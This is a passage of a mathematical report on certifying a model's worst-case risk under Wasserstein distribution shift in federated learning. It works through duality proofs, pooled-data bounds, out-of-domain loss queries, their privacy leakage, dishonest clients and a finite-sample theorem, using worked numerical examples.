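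$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\leq\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z)]=\inf_{\gamma\geq0}\left\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\phi_\gamma(z)]\right\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(z)=\sup_{z'}\left\{\ell(z')-\gamma\,c(z,z')\right\}.$$

The left side requires a search over all distributions near $P$. The right side is its dual and requires a search over a single number. The only expectation in the dual is over $P$, and we have samples from $P$.

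The number $\gamma$ is the penalty for each unit of shift, and $\phi_\gamma(z)$ is the highest value that the loss minus the total penalty can reach when the data point $z$ is moved. In the example, a correctly read photograph of brightness $x$ becomes an error if it moves by $0.9-x$, so $\phi_\gamma$ is the larger of 0 and $1-\gamma(0.9-x)$. The table applies this formula to all Hong Kong photographs together, of which a quarter are at 0.2, a quarter at 0.6 and half at 0.8.

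| Shift radius | Price γ | Photographs at 0.8 that fail | At 0.6 | At 0.2 | Worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 3.3 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 1.4 | 100% | 100% | 43% | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

At radius 0.08, for instance, $\gamma=1/0.3$ and $\phi_\gamma$ is 2/3 for the photographs at 0.8 and zero for the others. The dual is $0.08/0.3+0.5\times2/3=0.60$, as in the table. The worst shift first causes errors on the photographs closest to failure. Each further unit of radius then adds fewer errors, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which it adds them. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the worst case uses the whole radius whenever the optimal $\gamma$ is positive. If the optimal $\gamma$ is zero, the radius is large enough to move everything to where the loss is highest.

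The brighter New York cameras are at distance 0.1, where the bound is 0.67. The true risk is 0.5, because part of that distance comes from brightening indoor photographs that the model still gets right. In the worst case, all of the distance would come from changes that increase the risk.

### Why the two sides are equal

That the dual is an upper bound follows directly from the definition of $\phi_\gamma$. For every $z$ and $z'$, $\ell(z')\leq\phi_\gamma(z)+\gamma c(z,z')$. Averaging over the cheapest plan from $P$ to any $Q$ within the radius gives

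$$\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim Q}[\ell(z')]\leq\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\phi_\gamma(z)]+\gamma\varepsilon.$$

This holds for every $\gamma\geq0$, so a server that chooses a poor price gets a loose bound but not a false one.

Proving equality takes more work. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives the shortest argument. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the worst-case loss at radius $\varepsilon$. If $Q_1$ is within $\varepsilon_1$ of $P$ and $Q_2$ is within $\varepsilon_2$, then their equal mixture is within the average of the two radii, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. The same reasoning works for unequal mixtures, so $V$ is concave and, at every positive radius, equals the minimum of the straight lines that lie on or above it.

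A line of slope $\gamma$ needs an intercept of at least $\sup_\varepsilon\{V(\varepsilon)-\gamma\varepsilon\}$ to lie above $V$. This expression penalizes movement at rate $\gamma$ instead of limiting the total, so each data point can move to its own best location independently of the others. The smallest intercept is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\phi_\gamma(z)]$. The lowest line of slope $\gamma$ above $V$ has height $\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\phi_\gamma(z)]$ at radius $\varepsilon$, and minimizing this height over $\gamma$ gives $V(\varepsilon)$.

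Zhang and colleagues need a technical condition to interchange the supremum and the expectation, but they allow any measurable loss and even infinite costs. Blanchet and Murthy's earlier theorem requires an upper semicontinuous loss. For a 0-1 loss, this means the set of errors must include its boundary, as it does in the example. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove a less general version with standard convex duality and use it to train neural networks. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann survey the wider field in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

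The dual formula can fail at radius zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at a single point and 1 everywhere else, with all of $P$ at that point. The true loss is 0, but the worst case is 1 at any positive radius, and the dual formula gives 1 even at radius zero.

The dual also improves on a simpler certificate, which adds a fixed multiple of the radius to the source risk. If the loss rises by at most $s$ per unit of cost, moving a data point cannot increase the loss minus $s$ times the cost, so $\phi_s(z)=\ell(z)$ and the dual at $\gamma=s$ is the source risk plus $s\varepsilon$. Najafi and colleagues object that such penalties do not account for the model's robustness. Minimizing over $\gamma$ does account for it, and helps most when the loss is steep in only a few places.

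### The pooled data give the same bound

The target differs from the source in its clients, whereas the formula above is about a single data distribution. For the average risk, this makes no difference. Let $\bar\mu$ be the pooled distribution of the source population. Then

$$\sup_{\mu':\,\mathbb{W}_c(\mu,\mu')\leq\varepsilon}R(\mu')=\sup_{Q:\,W_c(\bar\mu,Q)\leq\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(z)]=\inf_{\gamma\geq0}\left\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\bar\mu}[\phi_\gamma(z)]\right\}.$$

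The first equality is derived here in two ways. One uses the dual that Najafi and colleagues obtain by treating each client's distribution as a single point:

$$\sup_{\mu':\,\mathbb{W}_c(\mu,\mu')\leq\varepsilon}R(\mu')=\inf_{\gamma\geq0}\left\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\left[\sup_Q\left\{R(h,Q)-\gamma W_c(P,Q)\right\}\right]\right\}.$$

The inner supremum has a penalty term but no distance constraint, so it equals $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}[\phi_\gamma(z)]$, as in the proof above. By the definition of $\bar\mu$, the expression in braces becomes $\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\bar\mu}[\phi_\gamma(z)]$, the dual of the pooled problem.

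This route requires duality on a space whose points are distributions. Najafi and colleagues cite a proposition by Sinha and colleagues, which covers data in finite-dimensional space. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem is the safer reference because it holds on any complete separable metric space.

The other proof works directly with the transport plans and uses duality only in the last step of the formula, for ordinary data. It assumes that optimal plans exist, which is true for lower semicontinuous costs.

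*From clients to pooled data.* Take a target population $\mu'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and the cheapest matching of source clients with target clients. For each matched pair, take the cheapest plan that turns the source client's data into the target client's. Now draw a matched pair at random and move a data point by that pair's plan. The combined procedure is a transport plan from $\bar\mu$ to $\bar\mu'$, and its average cost is $\mathbb{W}_c(\mu,\mu')$. So

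$$W_c(\bar\mu,\bar\mu')\leq\mathbb{W}_c(\mu,\mu')\leq\varepsilon.$$

Since $R(\mu')$ is the expected loss on $\bar\mu'$, the pooled worst case is at least as high as the worst case over populations. *Nested superposition principle for random measures* (2025) similarly treats the distance between populations as a minimum over either matchings of distributions or randomly drawn transport plans.

*From pooled data to clients.* Take any $Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\bar\mu$, and the cheapest plan $\pi$ between them. For each data point $z$, the plan gives a distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid z)$ of destinations. Let every client move their own data by this common rule, so that a client with distribution $P$ ends up with $P^\pi=\int\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,dP(z)$. Let $\mu'$ be the population of these altered clients. Its pooled distribution is exactly $Q$, so its average risk is the expected loss on $Q$. It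 is also within the radius, because

$$\mathbb{W}_c(\mu,\mu')\leq\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\left[W_c(P,P^\pi)\right]\leq\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid z)}\left[c(z,z')\right]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\leq\varepsilon.$$

The worst case over populations is therefore at least as high as the pooled one, and the two are equal.

In the photograph example with radius 0.08, the common rule brightens all outdoor photographs to 0.9, which uses a local radius of 0.1 for each outdoor client. It also ruins 40% of the photographs at 0.6, which uses a local radius of 0.06 for each indoor client and raises that client's risk to 0.2. The radii average 0.08 and the risks average 0.60, as in the table.

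### When the division into clients matters

The chi-square bound for clients A, B and C nearly doubled when individual data points could be reweighted instead of whole clients. By contrast, pooling the data gives a Wasserstein shift of the population no extra freedom, because such a shift can already alter any data point of any client.

For the average risk, the bound therefore depends only on the pooled data and not on how they are divided among clients. Suppose that in Macau every client has the full Hong Kong mixture, with a quarter of their photographs at 0.2, a quarter at 0.6 and half at 0.8. The bounds for Macau are those in the table. (With a finite sample the division still matters, since a few clients with many photographs each may represent the population badly.)

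The developer also needs a radius only for the pooled distance, which is never larger than the distance between populations and can be much smaller. Hong Kong and Macau are 0.2 apart as populations, because every client's distribution has to change to turn one population into the other, but their pooled distributions are identical. A developer who tests in Hong Kong and deploys in Macau can therefore use a radius of zero to bound the average risk.

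The form with separate clients is still useful because each client can average $\phi_\gamma$ over its own data, and $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\bar\mu}[\phi_\gamma(z)]$ is an average of those client averages. The server can therefore obtain the pooled bound without pooling any data.

Two cities with the same worst average risk can differ in the share of clients for whom the model can fail completely. With a radius of 0.05, the worst average is 0.5 in both Hong Kong and Macau. In Hong Kong, ruining all of an outdoor client's photographs requires a shift of 0.1, so the radius is large enough to do this to every outdoor client, and the model can fail completely for 50% of clients. In Macau, ruining all of one client's photographs requires a shift of 0.30, so the same radius allows complete failure for only 17% of clients.

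### What should a move cost?

The radius has no meaning until the cost is fixed. For images, the most obvious cost is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, but it is often a poor choice. Suppose a greyscale image has 100 by 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel moves the image by $\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.1^2}=10$. Turning a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels white also moves it by 10, even though this could erase the only object in the picture.

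Neural networks make the problem worse, since tiny changes to an image can alter their predictions. Suppose that for any photograph, some change of 0.005 per pixel, invisible to the eye, makes the model wrong. Such a change has length 0.5. Any radius of 0.5 or more would then permit errors on every photograph, so the certificate would be 1. This includes the radius of 10, which is large enough to cover the brighter cameras. Sinha and colleagues offer guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

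One alternative is to measure distance between learned features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image before it classifies it. A harmless change in brightness may then move an image only a very small distance. But if the features come from a separate network, two images with the same features are at distance zero even when the tested model classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. In that case, $\phi_\gamma$ is 1 for every $\gamma$. Using a separate network can therefore make the bound worse when invisible changes to an image leave its features the same but alter the tested model's prediction.

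Using the tested model's own final features avoids these errors if labels can't change, because the model's prediction depends only on those features. But the radius then means something different for each model. Halving all the features and doubling the last layer's weights on them halves every distance but leaves every prediction unchanged. A developer therefore can't compare two models at the same radius without first putting their features on a common scale.

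A developer can also exclude changes they consider impossible by assigning them an infinite cost. Sinha and colleagues suggest doing this for any change outside a small region of an image. A hospital could likewise let laboratory values vary but keep each patient's age fixed.

The bound also depends on how the transport cost grows with distance. Sinha and colleagues typically use squared distance, under which a few long moves add up to more than many short ones covering the same total distance. Radii are then in squared units, so the brighter cameras are at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and their bound falls from 0.67 to 0.56. Capping every photograph's move at 0.1 would give exactly 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues extend the duality theorem to caps of this kind. In *Optimal Transport with Optimal Transport Cost*, Emami and Pass (2024) study the squared version between populations and find conditions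 under which the optimal matching sends each source distribution to a single target distribution.

### Labels that may or may not change

Najafi and colleagues give as their example the cost

$$c(z,z')=\lVert x-x'\rVert_2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

which lets inputs change but forbids any change of label. Their theorem for Wasserstein shifts, however, assumes that the cost is bounded. The proof uses this assumption to limit each client's local radius and to show that $\phi_\gamma$ changes by at most $R\,|\gamma-\gamma'|$ when the price changes from $\gamma$ to $\gamma'$, where $R$ is the largest cost.

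The mismatch is easy to repair if the inputs are bounded. No plan with a finite cost changes a label, and $\phi_\gamma$ never selects a new label, because doing so would raise the loss by at most 1 at infinite cost. (At $\gamma=0$ this requires treating $0\cdot\infty$ as $\infty$, as Zhang and colleagues do.) So $R$ need only be the largest cost of a move that keeps the label, which is 100 for the grey images.

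The developer could instead give label changes a large finite transport cost $M$. Within radius $\varepsilon$, at most a share $\varepsilon/M$ of the data can then change label. Undoing those changes lowers the expected loss by at most $\varepsilon/M$, so the bound is at most $\varepsilon/M$ higher than with an infinite cost. But a very large $M$ increases the sampling slack, which grows with the largest transport cost.

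Forbidding label changes makes sense when a new camera photographs the same kinds of objects, but it excludes any target with different label proportions. Half of the patients at the hospital described earlier were ill, compared with a fifth at the target hospital, so the distance between the two hospitals is infinite if label changes are forbidden. For the average risk, only the pooled label proportions have to agree. Individual clients may have quite different proportions, even though the distance between the populations is then infinite.

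Assigning a finite distance $M$ to a label change doesn't help much with label shift. At least 30% of the patients would have to change label, so the radius would have to be at least $0.3M$. That radius also allows the labels of 30% of all patients to change, all of them patients the model classifies correctly, which raises the error from 20% to 50%. The bound is therefore at least 50% whatever the value of $M$, while the true error under label shift was 26%. Wasserstein distance is unsuitable for a change in how common an illness is, which reweighting describes more directly.

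## What each client must be asked

Clients' ordinary losses are enough to bound the average risk only if the proportions of clients change but each client's data stay the same. Suppose two models both have losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 on clients A, B and C. Every data point that the first model gets right is at least 0.1 away from the nearest input that it gets wrong. For the second model, that distance is always 0.001. Moving the data by an average of 0.001 can raise the second model's loss to 1 on all three clients, while the first model's losses can rise by at most 0.01.

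A server that receives only the three losses must give both models the same bound. The second model's distance could be arbitrarily small, so at any positive radius the only certificate valid for every model is 1. The server has the model and could examine where it fails, but it has no information about how much of the clients' data lies near those failures.

### The out-of-domain loss query

Najafi and colleagues therefore let the server ask for more. It sends client $k$ the model and a local radius $\rho\geq0$, and the client returns a single number, the worst expected loss over all distributions within $\rho$ of its own data:

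$$V_k(\rho)=\sup_{Q:\,W_c(\widehat P_k,Q)\leq\rho}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(y,h(x))\right].$$

Here $\widehat P_k$ is the client's dataset, treated as a distribution with equal weight on each data point. This is the out-of-domain loss query, which returns the ordinary loss $L_k$ when $\rho=0$. The server chooses the radii and can query the same client at several of them, up to the number of queries the client accepts.

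To compute the answers for A, B and C, we need to know how far their data lie from an error. We measure each move by its distance, capped at 1.

| Client | Already wrong | Distance of the rest from an error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% at 0.2, 40% at 0.8 |
| B | 20% | 30% at 0.1, 50% at 0.5 |
| C | 5% | 95% at 0.5 |

As with the photographs, the worst shift moves the closest data first. For A, turning a share $s$ of the data into errors costs $0.2s$, so the loss rises at a rate of $1/0.2=5$ per unit of radius. After a radius of $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, the whole nearby half is wrong and the loss is 0.60. The remaining data cost 0.8 each, so the slope falls to 1.25 until everything is wrong at $\rho=0.42$. The same calculation for B and C gives

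$$\begin{aligned}V_A(\rho)&=\min\{0.10+5\rho,\;0.475+1.25\rho,\;1\},\\ V_B(\rho)&=\min\{0.20+10\rho,\;0.44+2\rho,\;1\},\\ V_C(\rho)&=\min\{0.05+2\rho,\;1\}.\end{aligned}$$

| Local radius | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.28 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

B's loss rises faster at first, but only up to a radius of 0.03, while A's keeps rising with a slope of 5 until 0.10. At that radius the two losses are nearly equal, although A's ordinary loss is half of B's.

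(A real dataset consists of whole photographs, but the worst distribution may move only part of a photograph's probability. Otherwise the curves would rise in steps.)

### Why the curves always flatten

All three curves are concave, and this is true for any model, loss and dataset. The mixing argument from the duality proof shows this for a client's dataset too. Mixing the worst distributions for two radii $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, averages their losses, and mixing their transport plans averages the costs, so

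$$V_k(\lambda\rho_1+(1-\lambda)\rho_2)\geq\lambda V_k(\rho_1)+(1-\lambda)V_k(\rho_2).$$

Because $V_k$ is concave, a few answers are enough to bound a client's loss at other radii. If A answers 0.10 at radius 0 and 0.20 at radius 0.02, the line through these two points lies on or above the curve at every larger radius. A's loss at 0.05 is therefore at most 0.35, which is its exact value in this case. If the client also returned the $\gamma$ it used, a single answer would bound the whole curve, because $V_k(\rho')\leq V_k(\rho)+\gamma(\rho'-\rho)$ for every $\rho'$.

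The concavity of each $V_k$ also fills a gap in the paper. Najafi and colleagues argue that the server can combine the answers efficiently because each $V_k$ never falls as the radius grows, which they take to make the sum of the answers quasi-concave. That property alone isn't enough. For example, $\rho_1^2$ and $\rho_2^2$ never fall as the radii grow, but their sum is not quasi-concave. A sum of concave functions is concave, and therefore quasi-concave.

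### How a client computes its answer

The client can use the duality theorem on its own $n_k$ data points $z_i$:

$$V_k(\rho)=\inf_{\gamma\geq0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\phi_\gamma(z_i)\right\},$$

where $\phi_\gamma(z_i)$ is again the highest value of $\ell(z')-\gamma\,c(z_i,z')$ over all destinations $z'$.

The search over $\gamma$ is easy because the expression in braces is convex in $\gamma$ and its minimizer is at most $1/\rho$. For any larger $\gamma$, the term $\gamma\rho$ alone exceeds 1, while $\gamma=0$ gives a value of at most 1.

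Computing $\phi_\gamma$ is difficult because it requires finding the worst place to move each data point. With 0-1 loss, the client would only need each point's distance $d_i$ from the nearest error, because $\phi_\gamma(z_i)=\max\{0,1-\gamma d_i\}$ for a point that the model gets right. Sorting these distances would produce the whole curve. But the distances are hard to find for a neural network. Building on earlier work by Katz and others, Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, a common type of unit that replaces negative values with zero. No known method solves all such problems in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

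They also identify a tractable case, in which the loss is smooth and the cost is half the squared distance. The matrix of second derivatives of $\ell(z')-\gamma c(z_i,z')$ is then $\nabla^2\ell-\gamma I$. If $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in every direction, the function is concave whenever $\gamma\geq L$. Every local maximum is then a global one, so a client that follows the gradient upward from the original data point will reach the maximum.

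The appendix of Najafi and colleagues, which summarises this method, states the condition the wrong way round. It assumes a lower bound on the curvature, $\nabla^2\ell\succeq-\beta I$, and concludes that the function is concave for $\gamma\geq\beta$. The loss $\ell(x)=x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ is a counterexample. Its second derivative is 2, so $\beta=0$ satisfies the assumption, and the function should be concave for every $\gamma\geq0$. But the second derivative of $x^2-\gamma x^2/2$ is $2-\gamma$, which is positive whenever $\gamma<2$. The correct condition is $\gamma\geq L$, and $L=2$ for this loss.

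Sinha and colleagues also require the cost function to be strongly convex, and the paper's example, plain Euclidean distance, is not. Distance grows linearly as a point moves away, so subtracting a multiple of it can't make the loss curve downwards. For example, $x^2-\gamma|x|$ curves upwards on both sides of zero for every $\gamma$. The answers for A, B and C above use 0-1 loss and plain distance, so they are outside the tractable case on both counts. We could compute them only because we were given the distances.

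The condition $\gamma\geq L$ also limits the radius. The best $\gamma$ is the slope of $V_k$, which falls as $\rho$ grows because $V_k$ is concave, so values of at least $L$ belong to small radii. When Sinha and colleagues trained a smooth network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the function was concave for 98% of the training data at the $\gamma$ they chose. At half that value, concavity failed for more than 10% of the data. They say that for large shifts their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

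A client can still report a valid bound when the radius $\rho$ is large. Every value of $\gamma$ gives an upper bound, so the client can fix $\gamma=L$ and report $L\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_L$, or 1 if that is smaller. The reported bound then rises linearly with $\rho$ until it reaches 1, even where the true curve would flatten.

### When the search misses the worst case

Clients may instead run a local search for values of $\gamma$ below $L$ and report whatever it finds, but this is dangerous. If the loss is again $x^2$ and all of a client's data are at $x=0$, the true answer is $V(\rho)=2\rho$ up to $\rho=0.5$. The gradient is zero at $x=0$, so a search that starts there never moves and returns $\phi_\gamma=0$ for every $\gamma$. The correct value at $\gamma=0$ is 1. When the client minimises over $\gamma$, it picks $\gamma=0$, where the search's error is largest, and reports a loss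 of 0 at every radius.

Starting slightly to one side of zero would solve the problem here. For a deep network, restarting the search from many places may also help, but it can't prove that the highest peak found is the highest overall. A harmful input that the client finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a certificate requires proof that no input is worse.

Suppose the nearest error for half of A's data is at a distance of 0.2, but a search finds one only at 0.4. A then reports 0.225 at radius 0.05, although the true value is 0.35. If a verification program could prove only that these data are safe up to a distance of 0.1, A would report 0.60, a loose bound that the server can still rely on.

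*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) compares the methods now in use. Computing the worst case exactly is intractable in general. The Lipschitz bound, the simpler certificate, adds a fixed multiple of the radius. It is valid but often conservative, and it doesn't exist for 0-1 loss, which is discontinuous. The other common method multiplies the radius by the size of the gradient at the data points. It gives an approximation for very small radii, not an upper bound.

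Chu's own bound covers discontinuous losses. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest possible increase in the loss of any data point in the set when that point moves by at most $t$, and let $C$ be the smallest concave function that is at least $\Delta$ everywhere. If a plan moves data by an average of $\rho$, the average increase in loss is at most the average of $C$ over the lengths of the moves. Since $C$ is concave, that average is at most $C(\rho)$, so $V_k(\rho)\leq L_k+C(\rho)$.

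For A, $\Delta$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.2, so $C(\rho)=\min\{5\rho,1\}$. The bound at radius 0.05 is 0.35, which is exact. At radius 0.20 the true answer is 0.73, but the bound gives the trivial value of 1 because it treats every data point as equally fragile as the most fragile one. Computing $\Delta$ for a network is also as hard as the original search, so Chu replaces $\Delta$ with an upper estimate built layer by layer. This estimate was tighter than the Lipschitz bound in a regression experiment on real data.

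### What the answers reveal

The client sends only loss values, not data or gradients. Najafi and colleagues say they know of no established attack that could effectively recover private data from these values. But they don't guarantee differential privacy, which would limit how much any one data point can affect what the server sees. They also leave open how much private information a client reveals by answering repeatedly.

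Exact answers can leak a great deal, as two examples derived here show. If a hospital reports the ordinary loss of a model that always predicts "ill", it reveals its share of healthy patients. Out-of-domain queries reveal more. Suppose a client holds one photograph $x$, of a dog, and the server sends a model that answers "dog" for every image except one chosen image $x_0$. If the cost is uncapped distance, then $V(\rho)=\rho/\lVert x-x_0\rVert$ for small radii, so a single answer gives the distance between $x$ and $x_0$. By repeating this with other choices of $x_0$, the server can work out the photograph, as a GPS receiver works out its position from its distances to satellites. For an image of 10,000 pixels, 10,001 such models are enough. A low limit on queries prevents this particular attack, and so does refusing to evaluate more than one model.

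Even an honest server with one model learns how the client's data are spread around the model's errors. It can work out from the corners of A's curve that half the data lie at 0.2 and 40% at 0.8.

Adding noise to each client's answers would give a formal privacy guarantee, and the out-of-domain query needs no more noise than an ordinary loss query. Because $\phi_\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, replacing one of the client's $n_k$ data points changes the average of $\phi_\gamma$ by at most $1/n_k$ for every $\gamma$. The minimum over $\gamma$ therefore also changes by at most $1/n_k$, whatever the radius. The standard method is to add Laplace noise with scale $m/n_k$ to each of $m$ answers, so that replacing one data point changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most $e$. With 20 answers and 1,000 data points per client, the scale is 0.02, and the noise in an average over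 500 clients at fixed radii has a standard deviation of about 0.001. With ten data points per client, the standard deviation is about 0.13.

The certificate then has to allow for the noise. In *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) study language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They want to certify that the answers accepted by a filter have an error rate below some target. Each client sends two noisy histograms, one of the filter's scores and one of the scores weighted by loss. When noise was added to existing certificates without adjusting their bounds, the bounds failed in 146 to 198 of 200 trials. The paper's own bounds, which include a term for the noise, never failed in the tests.

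The drawback was that the certificates were hard to obtain. The main target, an error rate of 10%, was never certified, even without noise. A target of 20% was never certified on one dataset, but on the other, a set of questions, it was certified in all 200 trials without noise and in 183 of 200 with fairly weak privacy. The privacy guarantee also applies to single records, so a person with many records gets less protection.

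Akter and colleagues allow for shift without using out-of-domain queries. They add a declared total variation distance to the bound. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Adding it covers a small share of entirely new data by assuming the highest possible loss on that data. But if every phone gets a brighter camera, the distance can be 1, which makes the bound useless. Private certificates for shifts that move all the data slightly still have to be worked out.

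### Clients who misreport

The analysis so far assumes that every client answers truthfully. But a hospital might understate its losses to look better, and a competitor's employee might overstate theirs to delay a release. Understated losses can make the certificate false, while overstated ones leave it valid but looser.

If the server knows that at most 25 of 500 clients understate their losses, it can replace the 25 lowest answers with 1. This gives the highest set of true losses consistent with the reports. For ordinary losses in the proportions of A, B and C, the replacement raises the mean from 0.117 to 0.164. The effect is larger when the server also allows for new proportions of clients, because the worst-case proportions may give extra weight to the clients whose answers were replaced. With a chi-square radius of 0.25 and no sampling slack, the bound rises from 0.148 to 0.265.

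Out-of-domain queries add a temptation of their own, because they take much more computing than an ordinary loss. A client could save the effort by returning its ordinary loss at every radius. The server can catch this. Answers must never fall as the radius grows, and they must be concave. With the cost capped at 1, a radius of 1 is enough to move every data point to an error, provided that the model has an error for each label. So $V_k(1)=1$, and concavity gives

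$$V_k(\rho)\geq(1-\rho)L_k+\rho\qquad\text{for }0\leq\rho\leq1.$$

If A reports 0.10 at a radius of 0.1, the server can detect that the report is false, because the true value must be at least 0.19. But A could report 0.19 undetected, even though the true value is 0.60.

Allowing for 25 dishonest clients also doesn't help if all 500 clients run the same search program and it misses the worst inputs, because all the answers would then be too low even if every client was honest.

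## From client answers to a finite-sample bound

The server assumes a single shift radius $\varepsilon$ for the whole population, but each client's answer depends on a local radius. Many combinations of local radii are consistent with the same $\varepsilon$, since some clients' data may shift far while other clients' data does not shift. Only the mean of the local radii is limited, so the server has to find the combination that gives the highest mean loss.

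### Dividing the radius

Suppose clients like A, B and C each make up a third of the population and $\varepsilon=0.04$, so the three local radii can total 0.12. B's loss rises fastest at first, by 10 per unit of radius, so the first 0.03 goes to B and raises its loss from 0.20 to 0.50. B's slope then drops to 2, while A's is 5, so the remaining 0.09 goes to A and raises its loss from 0.10 to 0.55. C gets nothing and its loss stays at 0.05. The mean of the three losses is 0.367.

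| Shift radius | Best radii for A, B, C | Worst average | Average with equal radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0, 0.03, 0 | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 0.04 | 0.09, 0.03, 0 | 0.367 | 0.317 |
| 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| 0.20 | 0.10, 0.28, 0.22 | 0.697 | 0.672 |

A server that sends $\varepsilon$ to every client can miss the worst case. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$ it would report 0.317, although some target within the radius has an average risk of 0.367. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$ equal radii do give the worst case, but the server can't determine this without more information about the curves.

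The dual confirms that no division does worse than 0.367. Let $M_k(\gamma)$ be the mean of $\phi_\gamma$ over client $k$'s data. By the duality formula, $V_k(\rho)\leq\gamma\rho+M_k(\gamma)$ for every price $\gamma$ and every radius. With $\gamma=5$, a data point at distance $d$ from an error contributes $\max\{0,1-5d\}$, and a point that is already wrong contributes 1. That gives

$$M_A(5)=0.10,\qquad M_B(5)=0.20+0.30\times0.5=0.35,\qquad M_C(5)=0.05.$$

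Their mean is 0.167. Whatever the radii, the mean loss is at most $5\times0.04+0.167=0.367$, and the division above reaches this value.

A cruder bound needs only the ordinary losses and the steepest slope of any curve. The mean loss is 0.117 and the steepest slope is 10, so the bound is $0.117+10\times0.04=0.517$. It treats every data point as if it were 0.1 from an error, but only a tenth of all the data are that close.

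Najafi and colleagues object to bounds that add a term depending on $\varepsilon$ to the ordinary loss, because this term doesn't vanish as the number of clients grows. In their example, the term is the largest increase in average risk that the shift could cause for any model in some class. If the class contains the earlier model whose errors lie 0.001 from every data point, the increase can be 0.883 and the bound is 1 for every model with these losses.

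That bound is clearly poor because the fragility of other models raises it even for a robust model. Its gap above the ordinary loss does not vanish as clients are added, but neither does that of the exact worst case, 0.367, which exceeds the ordinary loss by 0.25 however many clients there are. The steepest-slope bound has the same fault only if its slope is a limit for the whole class. Here the slope comes from the tested model, and the bound is loose only because one slope describes the curves badly.

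### The theorem

With sampled clients the server has to allow for errors in both the losses and the radii. Theorem 6.3 of Najafi and colleagues assumes a bounded transport cost and defines

$$\widehat U^*(\varepsilon)=\max_{\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K\geq\varepsilon/K}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KV_k(\rho_k)$$

subject to

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\rho_k\leq\varepsilon\left(1+\frac1K\right)+c_1\sqrt{\frac{\log((K+2)/\delta)}{K}}.$$

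With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem states,

$$\sup_{\mu':\,\mathbb W_c(\mu,\mu')\leq\varepsilon}R(\mu')\leq\widehat U^*(\varepsilon)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{K}}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_k}\log\frac{Kn_k}{\varepsilon\delta}}\right).$$

The paper calls $c_1$ a universal constant, but it depends on the largest transport cost $R$. Hoeffding's inequality gives $c_1=R/\sqrt2$.

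The proof compares each client's true distribution $P_k$ with the empirical distribution $\widehat P_k$ of its dataset. Let $V(P,\rho)$ be the worst expected loss over distributions within $\rho$ of $P$. Client $k$'s answer is $V_k(\rho)=V(\widehat P_k,\rho)$, whereas the quantity of interest is $V(P_k,\rho)$.

*From a target to local radii.* Take any target $\mu'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$ and the cheapest matching of source clients with target clients. For a source client $P$, let $\rho(P)$ be the mean distance to its matches. These radii average at most $\varepsilon$ over the source population. A match at distance $d$ has a risk of at most $V(P,d)$, and since $V$ is concave in the radius, the mean risk of the matches is at most $V(P,\rho(P))$. Therefore

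$$R(\mu')\leq\mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\left[V(P,\rho(P))\right],\qquad\mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}[\rho(P)]\leq\varepsilon.$$

This report derives this version of the step. Najafi and colleagues instead start from the dual. At the optimal multiplier $\gamma$, they replace each client's distribution $P$ with a distribution $Q$ that maximises $R(h,Q)-\gamma W_c(P,Q)$, and they take the distance between the two as $\rho(P)$. However, a client may have several maximisers, and not every choice works. At $\gamma=5$, any radius from 0 to 0.10 is optimal for client A. Choosing 0.10 makes the mean radius 0.043, which is over the limit, while choosing 0 gives a mean loss of only 0.217. The matching argument does not require choosing a maximiser.

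*From the population to the sampled clients.* The losses $V(P_k,\rho(P_k))$ lie between 0 and 1 and the radii $\rho(P_k)$ between 0 and $R$. Two applications of Hoeffding's inequality, each with failure probability $\delta/(K+2)$, give

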